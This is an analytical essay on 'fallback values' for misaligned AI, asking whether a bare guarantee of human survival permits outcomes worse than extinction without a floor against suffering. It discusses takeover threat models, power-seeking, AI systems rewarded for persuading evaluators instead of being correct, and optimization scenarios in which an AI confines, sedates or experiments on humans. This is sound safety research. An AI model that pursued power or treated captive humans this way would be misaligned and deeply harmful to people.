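# Survival guarantees for humanity without a floor against suffering

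## The idea of a minimal fallback value for AI

A minimal fallback value is a simple goal or constraint that developers would try to give an AI system in case they fail to give it a full set of good values. The usual candidates are keeping some humans alive and leaving humans alone. Some writers on AI risk hope that an advanced AI would pick up such a value by accident during training, and others propose instilling it deliberately. Either way, the value would matter only after AI systems had escaped human control, when it could determine whether people live and under what conditions.

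### Misalignment and takeover

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, or in line with human values. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. Developers train a large network on data and feedback rather than writing its goals by hand, and they can only partly predict what it will end up pursuing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two ways this training can go wrong. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The AI may also draw the wrong lesson from good training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored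 it and went to the old spot.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lays out the argument that more capable AI systems with problematic objectives would be dangerous. Power is useful for almost any objective, so such a system, if much more intelligent than humans, would plausibly have reason to seek power over them. The end point of that process is takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes. Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover in much this way in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He excludes power that AIs acquire through deals with humans, provided the AIs largely keep their side.

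Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time, while others find human extinction plausible. One current reason for worry is that AI companies are handing more of their own research to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns of a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents help build more capable successors that are also misaligned. People who work on fallback values mostly set aside the probability of takeover and ask what would happen after one.

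### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI indifferent to humans would still have reasons to kill them. Suppose the AI wants something unrelated to people and can get more of it with more resources. Living things contain energy, and the AI will harvest it as long as doing so yields more energy than it uses. If the AI also encloses the sun to capture its output, the Earth freezes. Humans who have built one superintelligence could also build a second, which might become a real rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than guarding against them forever.

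Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much else in that essay, replied that a more mundane mechanism matters more. He argued that an industrial economy growing as fast as it can would wreck the climate and the human habitat, even without any hostility toward humans. Greenblatt's list of by-products includes boiled oceans and a biosphere taken apart for materials.

Soares says that this argument covers only an AI with no concern for humans at all, and that the absence of concern needs a separate argument. Christiano thinks pure indifference is a less likely cause of death than several others: AIs killing people to win or keep power, AIs competing for resources in a war with one another, or AIs having particular preferences that conflict with human survival. Greenblatt guesses, in notes that Greenblatt calls low-effort and speculative, that around half of all living people would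 die in expectation after a takeover, with about a 25% chance of extinction. These estimates are too uncertain to rely on heavily, but anyone who finds them even roughly right has to consider worlds where misaligned AIs hold all the power and people go on living.

### Christiano's trillionth

Christiano's case for survival starts from how little an AI would gain by killing everyone, which he guesses is between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually command. Even a very faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is roughly $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or on honoring gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

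Christiano has in mind a narrow preference that weak agents who already exist get what they themselves want. Soares named it "pseudokindness" because "kindness" had too many other associations. Its strength, *k*, is the share of resources that an agent would devote to it. Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing humanity. If *k* is larger than *c*, and nothing else in the AI's goals counts against sparing humanity, humanity survives. On Christiano's estimates, *k* could be as small as one part in a trillion and still be enough, at least if *c* is at the low end of his range.

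Christiano gives several reasons to think an AI might have at least this small amount of kindness. Humans, the only intelligent species available as an example, spend well over a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures, although nobody designed them to. Evolution put little pressure on so small a tendency because it used very few resources, and the same would hold for an AI. Minds with many jumbled preferences also have many chances for one of them to be kind. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, which looks at least as promising as whatever made humans kind. The one counterargument Christiano found serious is that evolution mostly shaped humans before they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter and would eventually train out its kindness if that hurt performance. Christiano still estimates about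 a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions.

Soares grants that an AI which spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences "in precisely the right way" might well give living humans an enjoyable future, but he doubts that an AI would spend them that way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on a small one. Humans who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans would probably want to change them too. Giving an AI some humanlike values therefore differs from giving it all human values at a low weight, and Christiano's arithmetic seems to need something closer to the latter.

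Christiano answered that ordinary concern for others is less fragile than this. Someone who tries to help and finds that the recipients hate the help will usually try something else, even without a complete theory of what they want. Soares was not persuaded, but came away thinking it somewhat more likely that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. That shift raises the odds of survival but not the odds of a good life. Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, objected to Christiano that survival might be worse than death.

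### Backup plans

Christiano was predicting what an AI might happen to value, whereas other writers want to influence it. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, made an early case for "fail-safe" measures, which limit the suffering an AI causes if control over it fails. Gloor reasoned that to achieve a utopia, the right people have to build the AI, find a satisfying description of good values, put it into the machine, and avoid a long list of unforeseen errors. Avoiding the worst results might require much less. One of Gloor's proposals was a "backup goal", simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety criteria. Gloor recognized that it would be difficult to find criteria that people with different values could accept and to make the backup switch on at the right moment.

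Lukas Finnveden gave the idea its current form in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), under the heading of backup plans for misaligned AI. Finnveden asks which properties people would want a misaligned AI to have if it seized power, and how they could realistically have instilled them with methods too weak for full alignment. One answer is an AI free of spite, meaning it does not value frustrating others for its own sake. Another is an AI that cares enough about humans to give them "a small utopia, instead of killing us", while using most of the universe for its own ends.

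An obvious objection is that developers who could choose any part of an AI's values would choose good ones. *Strategic Moderation Goals*, which proposes another kind of "Plan B" goal, raises this objection to its own proposal, noting that the obstacle to alignment may be that nobody can control an AI's goals at all, which would put a simple goal as far out of reach as a complicated one. Finnveden replies that some properties may be easier to get than others. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let humans correct it or shut it down, might be an unnatural trait for a capable agent, but a lack of spite, or some desire for humans to do well by their own lights, need not be equally unnatural.

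Stastny (2025) suggested in *Plan B* that if an AI behaves well in training only to protect a hidden goal, developers might be able to nudge that goal. Almost any hidden goal would motivate the same good behavior, so training does little to determine which one the AI has. Stastny was also very uncertain about which properties anyone should want a misaligned AI to have.

A fallback also differs from the safety rules that companies already write. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (January 2026) reported that Anthropic's guiding document for its Claude models requires them not to "kill or disempower" humanity. A model that fully obeys this rule never takes over. A fallback concerns how a model treats people after it has disempowered them.

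### Three candidate targets and a benchmark

Finnveden's small utopia is a generous target. The more minimal proposals ask for less, and the differences between them are easy to blur.

A *survival guarantee* is a value or constraint that makes an AI keep some humans alive but does not specify how they live. The word "guarantee" describes what the value requires and does not imply that developers could make it hold. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that general guarantees may be unavailable for any fixed target once a complex system is operating in the world. This is a reason both to want a fallback and to doubt that one would work.

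A *non-interference target* requires an AI to leave humans alone but doesn't require it to help them. It restricts what the AI does to people, whereas a survival guarantee requires an outcome, so an AI could meet either one without meeting the other. Locking a few thousand people in a shelter could satisfy a survival guarantee, but non-interference would forbid it. An AI that stood by while everyone died of something it had not caused would break the survival guarantee without interfering with anyone.

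An *anti-suffering floor* requires that no protected being's life fall below a stated level, and it can be added to either target. The condition applies to each being separately, so a billion pleasant lives would not make up for one life below the level. Someone has to choose both the level and the list of protected beings. A floor that covered only living humans would not protect the minds Gloor worried about most, those an AI might create as tools, such as digital workers or the inhabitants of its simulations.

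These targets can be compared with the *extinction benchmark*, the quick death of all humans, which is assigned a value of zero. This zero is a reference point, like zero degrees Celsius, and does not imply that extinction is acceptable. The benchmark is sensible because a wholly indifferent AI would bring about something close to it, and a fallback is valuable only insofar as it improves on that outcome. A fallback that replaced a quick death for everyone with something people would rather die than endure would do harm.

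Writers differ on what counts as death. Redwood Research's estimates count a person as dead if an AI alters them without informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as dying. They also count uploads (people whose minds run as computer emulations of their brains) as dead if, on reflection, they would not accept their condition. Because some of the worst forms of survival are counted as deaths, the survivors look better off than they would if everyone left alive were included.

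### What "cheap" could mean

Do a survival guarantee and a non-interference target permit outcomes worse than extinction? An outcome is permitted if it would satisfy the value as stated, even if it is very unlikely. If they do permit such outcomes, does adding a floor against suffering fix the problem without major drawbacks?

The second question is hard to answer because a floor can be more or less demanding in three separate senses. The first is the share of its resources that the AI would have to give up. Forethought's remark that treating humans well would be "extremely cheap" uses this sense, since the solar system is a negligible part of what an expanding AI could reach. Christiano's figure of a trillionth does too. In his replies, Soares mostly doesn't dispute the resource estimate and argues about the other two senses instead, which is one reason he and Christiano so often seem to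 talk past each other.

The second sense concerns the work of defining the floor, which falls to humans. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes the hope that a simplified encoding of human values might capture enough of them for an AI trained on it to be good for humanity, and warns that any gap between the AI's values and human ones can lead to actions people would not want. A floor is one such simplified encoding. It looks far shorter than a full account of human values, but if nobody can say where the level lies without first saying what makes a life go well, the fallback has the same problem it was meant to avoid.

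The third sense concerns training. Developers would have to get the floor into the AI's goals and keep it there as the AI grows more capable. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. Finnveden is more hopeful but notes that developers can train an AI only on situations they can stage, which rules out a world where humans have already lost control.

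## What it means for survival to be worse than extinction

Wei Dai's objection to Christiano, that survival might be worse than death, could mean that individual survivors would be better off dead, or that it would have been better overall if humanity had died out. The second claim follows from the first only with several more assumptions, so two people who agree exactly on how the survivors live can still disagree about whether extinction would have been better.

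### Kinds of bad outcome

A *state worse than death* is a condition that a person would, on reflection, rather die than go on living in. The term applies to one person over a period of time. The length of that period matters because people accept dreadful weeks after surgery when they expect better years to follow.

A *life not worth living* contains, from beginning to end, more bad than good for the person living it. The comparison here is with never having existed. Someone who lives happily for seventy years and then ends up in a state worse than death may still have had a life well worth living. If an AI kept humans for thousands of years, nearly everyone affected would be born after the takeover. For them, a quick extinction would have meant never existing rather than dying.

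A *future worse than extinction* is one that ranks below the quick death of all humans. In the simplest case, it is worse for each person, because everyone alive would be better off dead and everyone born later has a life not worth living. More often, a future would be worse only *on balance*. Some people in it have lives worth living, and whether the misery of the others outweighs that depends on ethics as well as facts. A claim that a future is worse on balance is therefore incomplete without a stated ethical view. Yudkowsky calls an AI outcome worse than a quick death for everyone a *hyperexistential risk*, and wants designers to keep AI systems well away from such outcomes.

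An *s-risk* is defined by the scale of the suffering involved. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a 2016 definition by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, on which s-risks are risks of events that cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The sufferers need not be human. An AI that killed everyone and then ran trillions of suffering digital minds would cause suffering on this scale with no human survivors. An AI that tortured ten thousand captive humans, with nobody else left alive, would create a future worse than extinction on most views, but the suffering would be far too small in scale to count as an s-risk. A future could also contain suffering on a cosmic scale and still be better than extinction, if it contained vastly more happiness and happiness can make up for suffering.

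*Existential catastrophe* is the broadest of these terms. Nick Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Humanity could lose that potential without dying out, in an *unrecoverable dystopia*, which Ord (2020) describes in *The precipice* as a world with civilization intact but stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and the EA Forum's entry lists the three types. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one, which could presumably be quite pleasant to live in.

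These definitions measure a future against what humanity could have had, which is a different standard from the extinction benchmark. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a definition that shows the difference clearly. Let *E* be the expected value of the future before some event, *E′* its expected value once the event happens, and *X* its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The event costs this fraction of the value of humanity's future:

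(*E* − *E′*) / (*E* − *X*)

Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if the fraction of expected value lost is large, and suggests 90% or 50% as reasonable thresholds. Extinction loses exactly 100%, so a future worse than extinction loses more than 100%, assuming the future looked better than extinction to begin with. Suppose humanity's expected future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A dystopia worth 5 loses 95% of the value, so it is an existential catastrophe even though it is slightly better than extinction. A dystopia worth −5 loses 105%.

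An AI takeover could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if the survivors lived well. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans the way people have conserved giant pandas. Humanity loses nearly everything it could have achieved, but the description doesn't imply that the surviving humans wish they were dead.

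The definitions can also differ in the other direction. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and has them all tortured throughout their lives. The sadist then dies and things return to normal. With enough victims, this loses as much expected value as extinction would. Bostrom's definition would exclude this case because it requires permanent damage. Greaves sees a reason to exclude it, since it is unrealistic and real concerns are about lasting harm. But a comparison with extinction has to include suffering that ends, because people still experienced it.

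### Evidence that people rank some states below death

Health economists have assigned numbers to states worse than death for decades. On the EQ-5D questionnaire, people rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each, so it can describe 3,125 health states. A "value set" converts each state into a number, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. *Drop Dead* (2020) explains that any state people consider worse than dead must therefore get a negative value. NICE, which assesses whether treatments are good value for England's health service, uses these values to compare drugs. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) states that the values reflect the views of the public.

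*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and six coauthors, 2026) presents the newest UK value set, based on interviews with 1,200 adults using a method called time trade-off. For a state the person considers better than being dead, the interviewer asks how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If the answer is six, the state's value is 0.6. For a state the person considers worse than being dead, the interviewer instead asks them to compare ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter time in full health followed by death. A person who finds four healthy years just as good as the first option would give up six of the ten healthy years to avoid the bad state, so its value is −0.6.

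ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* gives the worst state on the questionnaire a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the older UK set from the 1990s. This means the typical respondent would give up more than half of a healthy decade to avoid spending the next decade in that state.

The share of health states that people value as worse than dead depends heavily on the method. In an earlier value set for England, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, found that the share was 5.1%, compared with over a third in the older UK set. The situation people imagine also matters. *Does context matter?* reports a choice experiment in which the share was 12.2% in the UK, 15.5% in Australia and 5.3% in Ireland. When respondents imagined being in palliative care with three months to live and limited support, the shares rose to 24.6%, 32.5%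 and 14.7%. Although the share varies, people in every one of these studies valued some states as worse than dead.

Most people answering such questions are fairly healthy. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern instead interviewed 180 inpatients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania between July 2015 and March 2016. All were 60 or older and had serious illnesses such as advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. The patients rated a series of conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" through "neither better nor worse than death" to "much better than death".

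*Worse than death?* (Albert, 2016), a summary by a palliative care physician, reports that more than 60% of respondents rated bowel and bladder incontinence, being confined to bed, and depending on a ventilator as each equal to or worse than death. Fewer than 15% gave those ratings to using a wheelchair, being homebound, or having constant moderate pain. The figures over 60% include people who answered "neither better nor worse". The Pennsylvania Gazette reported that slightly more than half chose "worse than death" for incontinence.

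In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, Rubin advised against taking the answers literally, noting that most of the patients weren't in the conditions they were rating. People are poor at predicting how they will feel, and a question about one impairment makes them focus on it and forget the rest of life. Patients may also have pictured different things, since incontinence can be an isolated problem or part of a general decline.

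People may prefer death for reasons other than how bad the condition would feel. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in Ghana for *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, and some preferred death partly to spare themselves and their families the cost of care. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show that the illness itself makes life worse than nothing. An AI that kept people alive at its own expense would remove that reason but not the others.

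### What people living in those states report

People living with a condition often rate it higher than people imagining it do. *Adaptation and illness severity* describes this as the typical result when researchers compare patients with healthy people, and notes that people with disabilities report levels of happiness close to those of everyone else.

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can move little except their eyes. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 35.8% of healthy people would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were locked in, and another 38.9% were unsure. But of 65 locked-in patients in a survey cited by *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, 72% said they were happy and only 7% wished for euthanasia. In the same survey, 58% would refuse resuscitation.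 Being happy, wanting to die and wanting to be resuscitated are evidently separate, and a single rating of life as better or worse than death can hide the differences.

This gap has two possible explanations. Patients may know better, because they have learned what the condition is like while outsiders picture mostly the loss. Or patients may have lowered their standards. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review of the arguments, includes both kinds of adaptation. Some patients arrive at what they consider a wiser idea of health, and others learn to want only what they can still have. An outsider could accept that a patient is content and still think the patient has lost a great deal.

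There is also some doubt about whether patients and the public really judge health differently. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, argued that much of the gap probably comes from how researchers measure health. Two meta-analyses described in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* reached different conclusions, and the larger and more recent one found that the two groups do differ.

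The survey evidence of states below death is therefore weaker than the raw percentages suggest, at least for illness and disability. But these studies don't show that people can adapt to anything, because the patients mostly had carers and some contact with other people, and could often refuse treatment. Surveys also miss the people who died or couldn't answer. People adapt to new circumstances that remain stable, and captivity or repeated experimentation might not be stable. Nobody has a value set for torture, but it is hard to believe that nothing done to a person could make death preferable.

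### From some bad lives to a bad future

If some states are worse than death, it still doesn't follow that a future containing them is worse than extinction. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

1. Some conditions are worse than death for the person in them.
2. Under the AI, some survivors would spend so long in such conditions, with so little to make up for it, that dying at the takeover would have been better for them. A value on the EQ-5D applies to a period of time, so a year at −0.5 followed by many good years does not meet this requirement.
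3. Some people born later would have lives not worth living, and it is bad that such people come to exist.
4. The harm to these people outweighs whatever good there is in everyone else's lives. This requires a scale on which different people's lives are comparable and a rule for combining them.
5. Nothing else about survival makes up the difference, such as the continuation of humanity or a chance that things improve.
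6. The rest of the universe is about equally good or bad whether humans survive or not.

So the future is worse than extinction.

The health surveys provide evidence almost entirely about whether such conditions exist. How long people would spend in them depends on what the AI does. The claim about the rest of the universe is easy to overlook. If the AI would run the same number of suffering digital minds with or without humans around, those minds don't affect the comparison between survival and extinction, however much their suffering matters. Greaves also mentions that some people think humanity's effects on other species are bad enough that extinction would be an improvement even now.

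Comparing and combining lives is the most contested step. Health economics offers numbers for it, but Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, report that critics question whether surveys of preferences can support comparisons between people at all. Cheng and colleagues also applied the new UK values to the answers of 7,169 English adults. Those who described their own health as "very bad" averaged 0.243. Only 1.2% of the sample scored below zero, which means that the public, on average, considers their health worse than being dead. Those people may disagree, and the survey excluded anyone living in a care home or other institution.

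If no life in a future were worth living, comparing that future with extinction would not require weighing some people against others, but the comparison does require it when some lives are worth living and others are not.

### One population and several verdicts

Suppose an AI keeps 8 billion people alive. For 95% of them life is dull and restricted but slightly worth living, at a welfare level of +2. The other 5% suffer terribly, at −50. For people alive at the takeover, zero means that the rest of their life is no better or worse for them than dying right away. For people born later, it means that their life is no better or worse for them than never existing. The figures are invented, but they make the disagreements easy to see:

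7.6 billion × 2 = 15.2 billion

0.4 billion × (−50) = −20 billion

Total = −4.8 billion

Quick extinction scores zero on the same scale. Ethical views differ on how to use these numbers, and under some of them the answer depends on whether the 8 billion people are already alive or are born after the takeover.

| Ethical view | If the 8 billion are alive at the takeover | If they are born later |
|---|---|---|
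| Total view | Worse than extinction, at −4.8 billion | Worse, at −4.8 billion |
| Person-affecting view on which creating people is neutral | Worse, if gains and losses add up across people | Neither better nor worse |
| Person-affecting view on which creating miserable people is bad | Worse, if gains and losses add up across people | Worse, at −20 billion |
| Priority for extreme suffering | Worse | Worse |
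| Value in continuation or recovery | Better, if that value exceeds 4.8 billion | Better, if that value exceeds 4.8 billion |

On the *total view*, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Everything before the takeover is the same in both futures, so it cancels out, leaving −4.8 billion for survival and zero for extinction. But modest changes to the numbers reverse the ranking. If the majority's lives are at +3 instead of +2, the total for survival becomes +2.8 billion. Survival is also better if the suffering minority is smaller than about 3.8% of the population, or if their lives are no worse than −37.

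The result therefore depends heavily on how bad suffering can be compared with how good an ordinary life is. In the example, one person's misery cancels the good in 25 other lives. The EQ-5D could hardly produce such a result, because nobody answering the time trade-off question can give up more than all ten healthy years, so no answer can score below −1. If 5% of people were at −1, the total would be negative only if everyone else averaged below about 0.05, which is barely better than being dead. Someone who thinks torture is far worse than −1 can fairly reply that this limit comes from the survey question and doesn't show how bad suffering can get. But then the −50 has to rest on judgment instead of the health surveys.

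*Person-affecting views* hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If the 8 billion people are alive at the takeover, extinction takes 2 units from each of 7.6 billion and spares each of the other 400 million a loss of 50. Adding these up favors extinction, as the total view does. Comparing the strongest individual complaint on each side also favors extinction, since 50 is more than 2. Counting the people who do better under each outcome favors survival by 19 to 1. Ranking extinction as the better outcome doesn't give anyone permission to bring it about, since that would mean killing 7.6 billion people who have reason to go on living.

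If the 8 billion people would be born later, then on a strict person-affecting view, extinction before their birth is neither better nor worse than the future they would have had, because nobody misses out by never existing. This holds even if all 8 billion would be at −50, which is hard to accept, so many people who like the person-affecting approach adopt the Asymmetry. The Center on Long-Term Risk states it as the view that creating someone whose life has more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating someone with a good life is at best neutral. If creating a good life is exactly neutral, the 7.6 billion people at +2 add nothing and the score is −20 billion. If the share of miserable lives falls from 5% to 1%, the total view gives +11.84 billion, which clearly favors survival, but the Asymmetry still gives −4 billion. This disagreement matters more the longer an AI keeps humanity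 going, because more people are born after the takeover.

Some views give *priority to extreme suffering*. Weaker versions count suffering for more than an equal amount of happiness. If suffering counts double, the total in the example is 15.2 − 40 = −24.8 billion, and it is negative even in the version with the majority at +3. On stronger versions, no amount of happiness can make up for certain forms of suffering. If life at −50 involves such suffering, one such life is enough to make survival worse than a painless extinction, however well the other 7,999,999,999 people live.

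This harsh result isn't specific to AI. Some people are already in extreme pain, and even a very good future run by humans would probably contain a few. Someone who holds the stronger view would also have to rank that future below a painless extinction, if extinction ended the suffering and nothing as bad replaced it. Critics treat this as a reason to reject the view. But people can worry about the 400 million people in the example without accepting it, as the Center on Long-Term Risk emphasizes. People disagree about what makes a future good, but nearly all moral views hold that severe suffering is worth preventing, so someone who is unsure which view is right still has a strong reason to prevent it.

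Person-affecting and suffering-focused views also cause trouble for Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe, which measures enormous loss against extinction. Greaves points out that people who hold these views may not think extinction is enormously bad, though they would probably still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. They can still use extinction as a zero point, but for them, describing an outcome as "better than extinction" is weaker praise than it sounds.

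People who hold the last group of views see *value in humanity's continuation or its chance of recovery*. They might think humanity's continuation matters apart from how well people's lives go. In the example, survival would be the better outcome only if that value were more than 4.8 billion units, or 0.6 per person. Anyone who holds this view has to say how large the value is and whether some amount of suffering would outweigh it. If no amount would, even a future in which every person would rather be dead could count as better than extinction.

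Suppose a recovered civilization would have 8 billion people at +10, or 80 billion units per generation, while an unrecovered one would stay at −4.8 billion per generation for just as long. Survival is then better than extinction in expectation if the chance of early recovery is above about 5.7%. One of Greaves's cases is a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. At 1%, the recovered future would need to be worth about 475 billion units per generation, roughly six times as much. A civilization that spread through space might easily be worth that, so a person who expects an enormous future after recovery can rationally prefer a grim survival to extinction even when recovery is quite unlikely. Someone who gives strict priority to avoiding extreme suffering would not accept this trade.

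A more general argument of the same kind, which the Center on Long-Term Risk attributes to William MacAskill, is that because people today are unsure what is valuable, they should keep humanity alive so that later generations can work it out and act on it. The Center replies that survival preserves this option only if humans keep control of the future. After a takeover by a misaligned AI, people could debate ethics for centuries and be unable to act on their conclusions.

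The survivors might also be wrong about their chances of recovery. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent and keeps this secret from everyone outside its inner circle. People organize a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime, which is reasonable given what they know, but they have no real chance. A misaligned AI could presumably keep such a secret at least as easily. Anyone who counts a chance of recovery in favor of survival would therefore need evidence about what the AI permits, since the survivors' optimism would be a poor guide.

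## What a guarantee of survival alone permits

Suppose a survival guarantee works exactly as its designers hoped. A misaligned AI takes over, pursues its own goals, and keeps at least *n* humans alive while doing so. Engineers and economists call this kind of problem constrained optimization. Write *x* for one of the AI's options, *U*(*x*) for how well that option serves the AI's own goals, and *N*(*x*) for the number of people alive under it. The AI then picks the *x* with

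the highest *U*(*x*), subject to *N*(*x*) ≥ *n*

The constraint removes every option that leaves too few people alive, and *U* ranks the rest. The survivors' welfare, *W*(*x*), appears in neither the constraint nor *U*, so it does not itself affect which option ranks highest, even though that option determines how well the survivors live.

### What happens to the missing variable

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

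Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal is at its lowest level in that state. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in its goal, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimizing.

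One of their examples is a website that ranks posts. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. If they program in only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each. If zero is the lowest possible score, diversity and well-being fall to zero and the total drops to about 14.

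The theorem only partly applies to the survivors' welfare, which looks like one of these missing features. It assumes that every feature competes for resources. Living space and medicine do, but letting people talk to one another might use none of an AI's resources. The lowest level in the theorem is also the level a feature has when the robot devotes nothing to it. For captive humans that means neglect, which could be terrible but isn't torture. An AI would make people worse off than that only if their suffering, or something that causes it, served *U*. It would use resources to make people healthy or cheerful if that served *U*. If *U* gave it no reason to change their welfare in either direction, how well they lived would be accidental.

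### Six ways to keep people alive

The numbers below are invented and unrelated to published estimates of what an AI would give up for humans to survive. They measure, in arbitrary units, how much the AI gives up by keeping *n* people in each way, minus anything useful it gets from them.

| Way of keeping *n* people alive | Net cost to the AI |
|---|---|
| Earth left intact | 1,000 |
| Decent enclosed habitat | 100 |
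| Crowded shelter, with humans altered to be content | 12 |
| Crowded shelter | 10 |
| Permanent sedation | 2 |
| Research colony with painful experiments | −5 |

All six options satisfy the guarantee, so the AI picks the cheapest, the research colony. Its net cost is negative because the results are worth more than the upkeep. For example, housing the subjects could cost 10 and the results could be worth 15.

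Making the guarantee stronger doesn't help. Suppose survival is a bonus *B* that the AI receives whenever at least *n* people are alive, instead of an absolute constraint. The AI receives the same *B* for every option in the table, so the bonus cancels out when it compares them. Raising *B* makes the AI willing to sacrifice more for survival if the options that require little sacrifice run out, but it doesn't change how the AI ranks the options. Christiano's trillionth is a claim about how large such a bonus would have to be, whereas Soares's reply is mostly about which outcomes would qualify for it.

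With these numbers, the guarantee is useless but harmless. If killing everyone costs the AI 0, an AI with no guarantee would still run the colony, because the colony costs it −5.

The guarantee does harm if the results are worth slightly less. At a value of 9, the colony leaves the AI worse off by 1, so an AI that was free to kill everyone would do so. An AI with the guarantee can't, and sedating everyone would leave it worse off by 2, so it runs the colony, and people who would have died quickly become experimental subjects. The same thing happens whenever the results are worth between 8 and 10, because an AI that has to keep people alive anyway can do better by using them, even if the results don't cover their upkeep. Below 8, the AI sedates everyone.

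The sign of the cost also affects how many people the AI keeps. If each additional person is an expense, the AI stops at *n*, and if *n* is 10,000, nearly everyone now alive can die without violating the guarantee. If each additional person brings a profit, the AI has a reason to keep adding people. The only profitable option in this table is the painful one, and a minimum headcount doesn't limit how many people the AI can subject to it.

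Removing the colony from the list would only make the AI switch to permanent sedation. A floor against suffering would work by removing options in this way, if someone could define it.

### Confinement

Confined people take up less room and pose less of a threat. Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's notes that an AI with only a slight motivation to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while the humans lived in a shelter. Soares raises the concern that free humans could build a rival superintelligence, which gives an AI a reason to kill them. If it can't kill them, it has the same reason to lock them up.

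The guarantee itself can add to the pressure. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins by doubting that Russell's warning applies to modest goals. An AI that wants to make exactly 15 widgets, and not as many as possible, seems to have little reason to disturb the rest of the world. But suppose it scores −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

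−Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²

Making 15 widgets on average minimizes only the second term. The AI also gains by pushing the variance close to zero, which gives it a reason to control its suppliers and anyone who might interfere. Keeping a set number of people alive is a modest goal of much the same kind. An AI that wants to be extremely sure that *n* people will be alive in a hundred years has a reason to remove whatever makes the number uncertain, including people's freedom to fight each other or to refuse to have children. Solitary confinement would maintain the number at least as reliably as a town would. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that separates humans so that they can't kill one another.

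Confinement doesn't have to be worse than death. A shelter with decent medicine, privacy and a few thousand other people might be a dull place where most residents were glad to be alive. A "terrarium" of happy humans is clearly better than extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares regard even that as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, but they are comparing it with a future in which humanity fills the stars. Another future Yudkowsky once described is harder to judge. It has everything people value except novelty, and the same best day repeats forever. It would be hard to call that a good future, even though none of its days seems worse than being dead.

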